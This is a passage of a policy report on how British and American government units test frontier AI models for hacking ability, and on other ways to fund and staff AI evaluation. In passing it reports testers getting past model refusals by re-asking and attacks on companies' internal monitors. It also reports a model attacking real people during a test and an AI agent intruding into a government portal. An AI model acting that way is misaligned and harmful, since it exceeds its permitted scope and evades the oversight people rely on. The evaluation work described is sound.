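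Some hacking tests still include challenges that the models tested can't solve. Irregular's FrontierCyber uses real software and hardware instead of an invented network, and success may require finding a flaw that nobody knew about. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra failed most of the medium and hard challenges and all of the hardest ones, called "Elite". Testers who use real products don't have to invent every difficulty themselves, because the makers have spent years securing those products. But the model found new flaws in widely used software, and a government that runs such a test has to keep any new flaws it finds secret and help the makers fix them, which adds work for a small team.

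### The deadline set by open-weight models

A new hacking ability usually appears first in a closed model, whose developer can limit misuse. Defenders have time to prepare until an open-weight model matches it.

AISI measured this gap in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. On short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On The Last Ones, a longer attack, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. The gap was four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025.

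Safeguards on the open-weight models did little to obstruct AISI's tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a task, and AISI got past this by asking again. At list prices, a 100-million-token attempt on a range cost about $1.19 with V4 Pro and about $85 with either of the two Claude models, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with Claude. More attempts make a low success rate less of an obstacle, but they don't make up for a missing skill, and V4 Pro did badly on The Last Ones.

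Kimi K3 narrowed the gap further on one measure. It completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, according to TechInformed. Mythos Preview had been the first model to do so, in April, a little over three months before Kimi K3's release. But American models kept a large lead on attacks that exploit flaws in software. The Decoder reports that the leading American models took full control in 20 of 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 did so in none. One success in ten on a poorly defended network is weak evidence that Chinese developers had caught up. Kimi K3's safeguards would not have slowed an attacker much, however. *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops ‘Without Pushback’* (Callahan, 2026) reports that they failed to stop the model from helping with offensive operations during the tests.

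Defenders can use the gap between closed and open-weight models to estimate their deadlines. If the count starts on 7 April 2026, open-weight models would match Mythos Preview between early August and early November of that year. The same gap gives a range of mid-March to mid-June 2027 for GPT-6.2 Astra. By then, for example, a hospital would need to have replaced machines that no longer receive security updates, and a software maker would need to have fixed the flaws that closed models can already find.

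Every delay in testing shortens this period. AISI published its findings on GPT-6.2 Astra two weeks after the launch, so defenders who waited for them still had roughly three and a half to six and a half months. If a government took five months to test a model and warn people about it, defenders would have two months at best, and the warning might come after the open-weight version was out.

The true deadline could be earlier or later than these estimates. AISI does not know whether open-weight developers can repeat the recent jumps in closed models, and it measured only hacking. Its testers also did little to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so the real gap may be shorter than the measured one. Criminals can also get a closed model from an illegal reseller long before they can download an equivalent. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven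 attacks*, reports an NCSC warning of 24 November that free hacking software, combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access, was making attacks faster and less expensive.

### Have the testers kept up?

AISI's faster work since 2024 supports the view that the tests finish in time. In 2024 it published its findings on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet four weeks after release, and in 2026 it needed six days for a far more capable model. Its findings on GPT-5.5 followed within weeks of those on Mythos Preview. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI concluded the jump in capability was not limited to one family of models. Learning this early is useful to a bank, for example, because it could no longer assume that Anthropic's access rules would contain the danger.

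AISI also had access to GPT-6.2 Astra before its public release, and could tell OpenAI that the model was able to break into a hardened network. OpenAI launched the model with tighter safeguards, though it is unclear how far AISI's results influenced them. This record suggests that government can measure a model before its release. However, it applies mainly to American companies that choose to cooperate, and even they left AISI out for part of September.

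The case against public units keeping pace is stronger on the second question, whether the tests can stay hard enough. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 reached the top of AISI's short hacking tasks in the spring, and two more models reached the top of Zero Energy the first time AISI used it. AISI has repeatedly raised its forecasts of hacking ability during 2026. Testers still notice each advance, but increasingly they learn only that a model has passed their hardest test. More money for computing would not fix this. AISI would need enough people to build the next test while others use the current one, and it would have to start on each test long before any model seemed to need it.

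Each side has some evidence on the third question, whether somebody can act before harm is done. Defenders of the testing bodies can say that AISI gave several months' warning before open-weight models were likely to match Mythos Preview. Critics can reply that a warning is worth less if the people who protect hospitals and power companies cannot try the model themselves. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* reported that while the White House was still negotiating access to Mythos Preview, the NSA and CAISI had the model but CISA did not, although CISA is the federal agency responsible for helping such organisations.

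Faster tests might not have prevented that autumn's attacks. The NCSC saw a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September, during the months when open-weight models were expected to catch up with Mythos Preview. But it found that the attackers were exploiting old, familiar weaknesses and that their AI tools gave them no abilities beyond those of a typical attacker. The organisations they broke into had needed basic security work, which could have begun years before AISI tested any of these models.

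## What happens to the findings

A timely finding is useful only if it reaches someone who can act on it. AISI and CAISI can tell the developer, who may repair the model, or ministers and security agencies, who may restrict the model or warn the organisations at risk. They can also tell the public, who can then check what companies and officials claim. AISI reported findings to all of these groups in 2026. The Trump administration largely stopped CAISI from telling the public, and it made its biggest decisions about AI models with little visible use of CAISI's tests.

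### Repairs by developers

The simplest option is for testers to report their findings to the company that developed the system. If they find a prompt that gets round a safeguard, the company adjusts a filter or retrains the model, and the testers try again if they still have access. AISI has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested. The British government's announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* credits the institute with helping companies fix such flaws before many people use the systems.

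System cards offer some independent support for that claim. According to Transformer, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's cards for Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI. This is good evidence that AISI's work reaches developers, but weaker evidence that CAISI's does not, because the companies choose whom to credit in the cards, and CAISI may have reported flaws in classified settings or spent more of its time measuring what the models can do.

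Official figures include little about whether companies fix the flaws AISI finds. In its annual report for 2025–26, DSIT credits AISI with testing more than 30 advanced models and securing access agreements with the major developers, which are both measures of activity. AISI's work comes under the ministry's goal of "technology you can trust", and the only indicator the report lists for that goal is the share of adults who have recently encountered potentially harmful content or behaviour online. That share doesn't depend on how many flaws AISI finds. A better record would give the date AISI reported each flaw, the date the company fixed it and whether AISI could test the fix, which it could not do for the universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5.

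AISI also attacks protections that customers never see, such as the monitors that AI companies use to watch their own models at work. In July 2026, it published early lessons from trying to defeat them. These monitors are among the few safeguards on a model that a company uses internally for months before release.

Developers have good reasons to repair a weak safeguard, since the fix is usually cheap and the flaw is embarrassing. A finding that a model can break into a company's network is much harder to address, because that ability comes largely from the programming skill that customers pay for. The developer can delay the model or limit who uses it, but both cost money. Anthropic chose to limit access to Mythos Preview, but only a government can require an unwilling company to take either step.

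### Warnings inside government

For its first two years, the AI Security Institute (AISI) shared its results mainly with government and AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. Some of that knowledge led to practical work. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre, which organises the defence of British public bodies, ran weekly hackathons in which officials used frontier models to search the government's public code for flaws, with help from specialists at AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre. The organisers' account, *When AI Leaves the Lab*, gives a sensible reason for the hackathons: a high score in a simulated network does not guarantee that a model can find and fix real weaknesses.

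*UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the teams found more than 400 flaws, which departments then patched. A separate central monitoring service has helped cut the time departments take to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight. The count of flaws doesn't show how many would have let an attacker in. Still, this is a rare case in which one can trace the whole path from AISI's measurements of hacking ability to repairs on government systems.

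These repairs did not stop a cyber-attack in late November that forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, said there was evidence that the attackers had used AI. Investigators have not established how the attackers got in, so nobody can yet say whether the hackathons missed the weakness or never covered it.

### Publication

AISI began to publish more, arguing that the public needed reliable information about rapid AI progress. Its reports can go out of date quickly. When AISI announced its first trends report in December 2025, it said that no model in its tests had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour. Seven months later, Mythos 5 attacked real people and organisations during an AISI test.

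AISI disclosed that incident promptly, although its own mistakes had contributed to it. *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reported the details nine days after staff discovered the attacks. By contrast, an OpenAI agent's intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal took months to detect and disclose, according to a security executive whom Muncaster quotes.

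Parliament has had a harder time getting answers. In a September letter in the UK Parliament record, a committee studying AI and the workforce complained that it had asked in July to meet AISI and waited almost two months for a reply. AISI then offered a date when MPs would be away for the party conferences.

### Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6

American officials knew about Mythos Preview's hacking ability in April but had no settled procedure for responding. CISA had no access to the model, CAISI lost its new director that month, and the White House was barely talking to Anthropic during the company's dispute with the Pentagon. According to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worried about what Mythos could do to the financial system, and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, took his concerns seriously and helped reopen communication.

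Officials argued for weeks about how strict government testing should be, which delayed the executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June. In May, the Commerce Department removed without explanation a section of its website about CAISI's new agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

In June, Anthropic released a public version of Mythos with extra guardrails. Soon afterwards, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter imposing export controls on the company, and Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. Export controls normally require a company to get a licence before supplying a technology abroad. American law can also treat access by a foreigner inside the United States as an export, which may explain why Anthropic did not simply block users in other countries.

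Lutnick signed the letter, but accounts differ on how much he shaped the decision. Transformer describes a competition to influence the president in which Bessent, Wiles, former AI adviser David Sacks and several business leaders seem to have mattered more than Lutnick. Axios gives him a larger role and quotes a senior official who praised him for "fixing a problem". Both accounts describe a small group of political figures. Amazon, for instance, took its concerns about Anthropic's safety to Bessent, whose department does not oversee AI testing.

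The same people argued about how to undo the decision. Bessent and Wiles pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council wanted terms friendlier to industry. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross had not treated the matter as urgent.

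In late June, two White House offices, Cairncross's and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* reports that the US government had never before asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. An unnamed source told Axios that officials intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability, and that they wanted to be sure of the safeguards.

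OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models, and had let officials preview what GPT-5.6 could do. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees he hoped for a wider release a couple of weeks later. GPT-5.6 Sol came out in July. The restriction therefore delayed OpenAI by a few weeks, whereas Anthropic had to withdraw products customers were already using.

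### How much CAISI's tests counted

CAISI appears to have tested Anthropic's technology only days before the company took it offline, and its director, Chris Fall, was reportedly briefed on what the model could do. But according to Transformer, Politico named seven officials who weighed in on the White House's response, none of whom worked at CAISI. Fall had technical meetings with Anthropic and the administration the following Monday.

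CAISI's results may still have helped convince officials that the models were dangerous. Without the results or the officials' notes, outsiders can't rule this out. But neither Transformer nor Axios mentions a new test result that persuaded officials to reconsider. The pressure to restore access came from the Treasury secretary and the chief of staff.

Tests played a clearer role in the GPT-5.6 decision. Lutnick told Altman that he wanted all relevant parts of the government to have tested and approved the model, according to Axios. That condition presumably covered CAISI, but Axios does not name the agencies or say what result would have counted as a failure.

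CAISI's head of safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead work on model alignment at OpenAI, and Transformer reports that many people rate the centre's technical staff among the best in Washington. Lack of skill is therefore a poor explanation for its small role. White House offices, meanwhile, were losing advisers who understood AI. Sacks had stepped back, and his colleague Sriram Krishnan and Cairncross's head of policy were about to leave. Officials had good reason to rely more on CAISI, but no rule required them to ask for its results or explain why they had set them aside.

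### The order to stop publishing

Shortly before the export controls, administration officials including Cairncross also told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government implemented the June executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relies on the Wall Street Journal. CAISI could still test models and share results with other agencies.

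The order came as officials grew more worried that people could use models such as Mythos for cyber-attacks or to develop biological weapons. Some secrecy was reasonable, because an attacker can learn from a detailed report which model to use and what to try first. Officials also wanted to protect the contents of the classified tests that the executive order was setting up. But a tester can publish a result without the method. AISI regularly publishes success rates and costs while keeping its most sensitive tasks private. Stopping the reports altogether therefore probably withheld more information than security required.

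Some officials also disliked the new arrangement because they thought the executive order assigned a new group to do work that CAISI was already doing. OpenAI had called for a stronger CAISI a week before the halt became public.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, on 30 June (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He accepted that the NSA's expertise is critical. He wanted the NSA and CAISI to work together, and CAISI to publish "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help researchers and companies build better tests. He also pointed out that CAISI's reports on security flaws in DeepSeek's models had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products.

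The halt was partial. CAISI still assessed two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so the kind of report Budd used as his main example continued for at least some time. But outsiders no longer got CAISI's assessments of American models, including the ones the administration was restricting. When officials held back GPT-5.6 for being "Mythos-like", outsiders had no CAISI result to compare with that description and had to rely on OpenAI, AISI and private evaluators.

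The loss of CAISI's public reports is easy to exaggerate, because most of the best-known ones since 2025 had covered Chinese models. But they stopped at a bad time, when the government had just begun to decide which American models could go on sale. Members of Congress started asking in August why the reports had stopped, and in November ABC News still described the centre as no longer publishing its research.

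### Reporting to the White House

In the ABC News article, the Associated Press also reported that the White House had gained more direct influence over CAISI. Two former officials said the centre's leaders had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both spoke anonymously to protect current staff, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the arrangement.

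Critics fear that officials could now alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Supporters think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. The events of June help the supporters' case. No interference or extra money had become public by early December.

The informality of the arrangement is itself a problem. If the president formally moved CAISI, there would be an order to read and an official for Congress to question. The Commerce Department is now officially responsible for CAISI, but the White House may be giving the instructions.

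Closeness to the president would also be less risky if CAISI still published its reports. An official who asked testers to soften a conclusion would have to worry that other laboratories might test the same model and notice the discrepancy. Without a public report, those laboratories have nothing to compare their results with.

### Who should lead the testing

These events reflect a dispute over whether a civilian standards body or the security agencies should lead, and the security agencies are ahead. The June order gave the main decisions to the NSA's director. In October, the president's Super Intelligence Force, which the director of national intelligence chairs, held its first meeting. It ordered a report on the risks of AI and asked Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to set up incident reporting, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim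 and Irwin, 2026).

The best case for the security agencies starts with the secret information that testers need. A model is dangerous to the extent that it adds to what attackers can already do, and much of the information about attackers is secret, as is the list of the country's weakest systems. The NSA has cleared staff and secure computers, and it can start defending a network on the day it learns of a threat. The president's advisers are also probably more likely to listen to an intelligence agency than to a small office in the Commerce Department.

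The case for a civilian lead rests on trust and on who can use the results. Companies have less to fear from a standards agency, which can also publish its findings and study dangers other than hacking. The NSA applies a standard that it sets itself and has a conflict of interest, because it gathers foreign intelligence partly by exploiting software flaws. If a model finds a new flaw, the agency may have a reason to keep it secret, even though a hospital would want to fix it.

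Many members of Congress want a larger civilian role. In October, Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican who chairs a Senate subcommittee on cybersecurity, wrote to the intelligence director and Kratsios. The Senate Commerce Committee announced the letter in *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*. The two senators wanted federal agencies to set safety standards and test models more rigorously, including for attempts to escape from a test environment, according to Johnson (2026), in *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*.

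A second letter, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2026) published on 17 November, asks NIST to develop evaluation methods and standards for defensive AI tools. It also asks CISA to spread those tools quickly, since organisations can take weeks or months to test and install a fix. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that three bills on frontier AI would go further, creating a new regulator in the Commerce Department and giving the government power to block dangerous models.

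Which side is right depends largely on who has to act on a finding. If a model threatens a particular military network, a secret warning from the NSA is faster and safer. If it threatens thousands of hospitals, water companies and small firms, the government can't brief them all in secret, and most have nobody with a security clearance. Frontier models create both kinds of danger, so dividing the work makes more sense than giving it all to one agency. The security agencies could run the classified tests while CAISI publishes what it safely can, which is roughly what Budd proposed. The Federation of American Scientists, which wants outside research centres to check the classified tests, concedes that this would take extra time and money.

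### AISI's letter to the prime minister

Britain already divides the work in this way. AISI is a civilian body that publishes, and it works closely with the NCSC, which is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. In October, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, gave AISI, the NCSC and the culture ministry the job of jointly developing ways to respond to and contain AI agents that get out of control.

AISI can also reach the prime minister directly. Its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, sent Burnham a four-page letter on 29 November 2026, and his office published it the next day. They wrote that AI companies were now using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They did not know how far this would go, or whether AI could eventually build more capable AI without human involvement, which researchers call recursive self-improvement.

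The letter also covered hacking, repeating AISI's earlier estimates of how fast models were improving and adding that the strongest models since February had improved even faster (Woollacott, 2026, *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*). On safety, the directors found "no reliable evidence" that current techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems (The Straits Times, 2026, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). They concluded that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them".

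These claims rest on different kinds of evidence. AISI measured the hacking trend in its own tests. The warning about losing control is a forecast, and the directors twice described the future as "highly uncertain". Burnham went a little further, adding in his own words that recursive self-improvement seems to have "come a lot closer in recent months", according to the transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026).

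Burnham read from the letter in front of the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs that questions prime ministers. He also told them that the NCSC had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. He gave no totals, and part of the rise may come from organisations looking harder for signs of AI.

*We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out the government's response, which was mostly political. Burnham will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. He wants the G20 countries to agree on a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027, under which humans would keep control of AI, developers would report incidents quickly, and independent experts would check how developers manage risks. AISI will publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and Burnham offered AISI's expertise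 to other countries.

Some of this was under way before the letter arrived. Burnham had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind the day before it was dated, and the £500 million his office mentioned for testing and cyber defence was already in the Budget. The letter looks more like a public version of advice he had been receiving than a sudden alarm. It was still useful, because MPs and the public could read AISI's reasoning on the day the prime minister relied on it. Nobody outside the American government could do the same with CAISI's assessment of Fable.

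Burnham's measures were weaker than his language. He ordered a rapid review of every department's cyber defences. His government is taking a bill through Parliament that would make essential services report serious attacks within 24 hours. It promised only to review whether the rules should cover government services, even though attackers had hit one days earlier. Burnham asked AI companies to be transparent and to work with AISI, but placed no new legal duty on them.

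### Expertise, authority and willingness to act

The two governments fell short for different reasons. AISI had the expertise to break GPT-5.5's safeguards, and OpenAI was willing to repair them, but AISI lacked the authority to delay the launch until it had checked the repairs.

Washington had expertise available throughout. In April, the administration had no agreed procedure and no clear leader, so authority was scattered. By June it had found the authority and the will to force a company's models offline, but apparently made little use of its own testers. A law confirming CAISI's existence would not have changed that unless it also required officials to consider CAISI's findings before restricting or approving a model. With GPT-5.6, the White House got what it wanted by asking, which suggests that political will can matter more than legal power when a company has just seen a competitor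 lose its products. Will alone explains the halt to publication, since CAISI had been publishing for years before officials chose to stop it.

In November, Britain had capable testers and a prime minister who listened to them, but little authority over the companies, most of which are American. Burnham's party has a majority in the House of Commons and could pass a law requiring developers to cooperate with AISI, but so far his government has chosen to ask them instead.

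## Other ways to close the gap: outside evaluators, industry fees and slower releases

A government that can't hire enough testers could rely on outside evaluators, charge AI companies for the tests, create an institution with freer hiring rules or make the companies slow their releases. Regulators of drugs, aircraft, reactors and banks have tried versions of most of these ideas, with mixed results. All four options still require some experts inside government, because officials have to judge the work that others do for them.

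### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators can watch a model during training and internal use, long before a government test would normally begin. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the safety lab Apollo Research, argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo adds that many risks depend as much on a company's monitoring and procedures as on the model. Apollo has an interest in the argument because it wants to do this work, but the dates of the attack support its case.

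In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on every frontier AI company to admit such evaluators and committed Anthropic to doing so. Sam Altman then promised the same for OpenAI, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

METR had already shown what outsiders could do with good access. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four companies shared their most capable internal models, the models' full written reasoning, and non-public information about how their staff used and monitored AI. Unlike the reviews under the June executive order, this exercise does not depend on a planned release, and METR designed it to be repeatable at regular intervals.

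METR then spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, from August to October, studying whether AI was speeding up the company's research. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and included interviews with some 15 employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

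METR published its findings a week after the work ended, but readers could check only part of the argument. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where the redactions mattered.

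In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This is decent evidence that METR can criticise its host. However, the public didn't learn of the disagreement until almost four months after that date, so outside evaluators can be slow too.

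Anthropic announced a deeper arrangement on 15 October. Six METR employees now have company equipment, office space and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A month later, OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers four organisations.

| Evaluator | Subject | Publication |
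|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models and practices | No veto, but Anthropic can redact agreed categories of information and decides what belongs in them |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine human control, and whether anyone would notice | Two reports; OpenAI has to confirm facts from staff conversations unless Apollo can establish them independently |
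| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

The OpenAI pilots are short. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce will have six weeks. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found that access under the programme was much more restricted than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz praised the choice of evaluators but thought Goodfire's role looked much like contract work.

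Under the terms published in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce can examine at least one model that only OpenAI uses, but it can't publish the results. Its full report will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The terms don't mention giving a copy to any government.

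Critics doubt that evaluators can check a company on these terms. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and close social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR has itself disclosed the social ties. The objection about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic compares METR's staff with resident bank examiners, but bank examiners work for the government and a bank can't remove them.

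Money is less of an obstacle for outside evaluators than for CAISI. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, nearly five times CAISI's funding for the year. Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, will also evaluate Anthropic's models. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic's share would average at least $200 million a year, about two and a half times AISI's research budget for 2026–27.

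That investment could produce many skilled evaluators, but Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should be independent and hold no shares in the company. Anthropic concedes that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation and no standard for what evaluators should see. The company plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support evaluators.

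Giving more evaluators deep access also gives thieves more places to steal a company's secrets from. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other they probed METR's systems. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information.

A government with only a few experts of its own could still make good use of embedded evaluators. An official with a security clearance could read the evidence Anthropic removed from METR's report and judge whether it supports the conclusion. The official would need real skill, because METR found that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. The government would also need an agreement to receive the full report. Britain and the United States could request that more easily than permanent access to the company.

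### Licensed auditors

AI companies choose their embedded evaluators and can end the arrangement. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed something more formal in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Their system would work in four steps:

1. The government decides what outcomes it wants, such as a limit on a certain kind of accident.
2. It licenses private regulators that can show they are able to achieve those outcomes.
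3. Every AI company covered by the law has to buy the services of a licensed regulator and follow its rules.
4. The government checks how well the private regulators do and withdraws the licences of those that fail.

Private regulators could pay market salaries and change tests without waiting for a legislature. They would also compete to find cheaper or better ways of checking models. The draft Great American AI Act adopts part of this idea by having CAISI license auditors, but Transformer notes that companies would not have to follow their auditors' recommendations.

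Competition can also reward leniency, because a company may prefer the auditor least likely to find a problem. Credit-rating agencies had an incentive to be lenient before the 2008 financial crisis, when the banks that created mortgage securities paid for the ratings. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006.

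Hadfield and Clark rely on government to prevent this by judging private regulators on their results. That works for common accidents but not for rare disasters. Suppose a careful regulator allows a 1% chance of catastrophe each year and a careless one allows 2%. Officials would probably see decades without a catastrophe under either regulator, so they could not tell from the record which licence to withdraw.

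They would have to repeat some of the auditors' tests instead. On the earlier illustrative assumptions, a full evaluation takes 18 person-weeks and a government tester has 22 weeks a year for this work. If private auditors carried out 50 evaluations a year and the government repeated 10, it would need about eight testers, plus people to design new tests. A body the size of CAISI could therefore oversee far more evaluations than it could run. But the eight testers would have to be as good as the auditors, and could probably earn more elsewhere.

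### The Boeing 737 MAX

American aviation shows the danger of delegating checks without enough people to oversee them. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long allowed manufacturers' employees to do part of its certification work, because it could never employ enough engineers to examine every component. When Boeing was developing the 737 MAX, an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw roughly 1,500 such Boeing employees.

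Boeing gave the 737 MAX new software, known as MCAS, that could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilot. The software relied on one sensor at a time. Boeing made it much more powerful during development, but important FAA officials did not understand the change. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, found that a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to the software in a simulator in 2012. Boeing considered a response that slow potentially catastrophic but didn't tell the FAA about the result.

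Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Congress responded in 2020 by tightening the FAA's control over the company employees who act on the agency's behalf. Congress kept delegation, with good reason. US airlines had no major fatal crash between February 2009 and January 2025, while manufacturers' employees continued to do much of the checking.

The FAA no longer knew enough about the aircraft to ask the right questions, and an AI testing body could easily end up in the same position. If auditors reported that a model had passed every test, officials would need to know whether the company had changed it since, how much computing power the auditors had allowed and which tests they had left out. Outside AI auditors would have an advantage over the Boeing employees because they wouldn't work for the developer, but they would still depend on it for information.

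### Fees from the industry

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) once had a staff shortage much like the one AI testing bodies have today. New drugs waited years for a decision, so in 1992 Congress allowed the agency to charge companies for reviewing their applications. In return, the FDA accepted deadlines for most reviews.

Industry fees helped the FDA hire more reviewers and approve drugs faster. The Government Accountability Office found in *Effect of User Fees on Drug Approval Times* (2002) that the FDA's reviewing staff grew by about 77% in eight years, from roughly 1,300. The median approval time for standard new drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 in 2001. The share of new drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons rose only slightly, from 3.1% before the fees to 3.5% after.

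In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn compared drugs that the FDA approved in the two months before a review deadline with drugs it approved at other times. The drugs approved just before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of getting a serious new warning on the label.

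Withdrawals are rare, so these estimates are imprecise. The true figure for withdrawals could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.3 to about 28. FDA staff disputed some of the data, and the researchers made corrections but kept their conclusion. Another explanation is that difficult drugs take longer to review and cause more problems later. But Carpenter and other colleagues found the same pattern in a larger 2012 study, so the deadlines probably did some harm.

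AI testers already work closer to their deadlines than drug reviewers do. The FDA normally has 10 months or more to review a standard drug, while AISI finished testing GPT-6.2 Astra only days before its launch. Fees could pay for more testers, but if companies demanded faster tests in exchange, they might have no more time than before. A better deal would give the testing body a minimum period with each model and let it ask for more time when a result is unclear.

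AI companies could afford these fees. A company paid about $4.3 million for a full drug application in fiscal 2025. If AI companies paid the same for each evaluation, 20 evaluations would raise $86 million, slightly more than the $84 million that the Institute for Progress estimates a full CAISI would cost. Alternatively, five leading developers could split the $84 million, paying about $17 million each, which is 0.1% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

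An AI testing body funded by fees would be harder to keep independent than the FDA. Hundreds of companies pay the FDA, so it depends little on any one of them. If five developers funded CAISI equally and one left, it would lose a fifth of its income. Payment would therefore have to be compulsory and should not depend on the test results. An annual levy would suit AI better than a charge per test, because the testing body could also spend it on testing models that companies use internally and open-weight models whose developers pay nothing. For its first decade, the drug law largely prevented the FDA from using fees to monitor drugs already on the market, a restriction that would make little sense for AI.

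A levy would not remove the limits on government pay either. Congress had to give the FDA special hiring and salary powers in 2016, more than 20 years after the fees began. The FDA can judge drug trials that it doesn't run because its own statisticians reanalyse the companies' data. A fee-funded AI testing body would need people who could reanalyse a developer's transcripts in the same way.

### A national laboratory

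The United States often gets round civil service rules by paying an outside organisation to run a research centre for one government department. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which Caltech manages, is the best-known example. These centres can recruit much as companies do, but they don't sell products and usually work for the department for many years.

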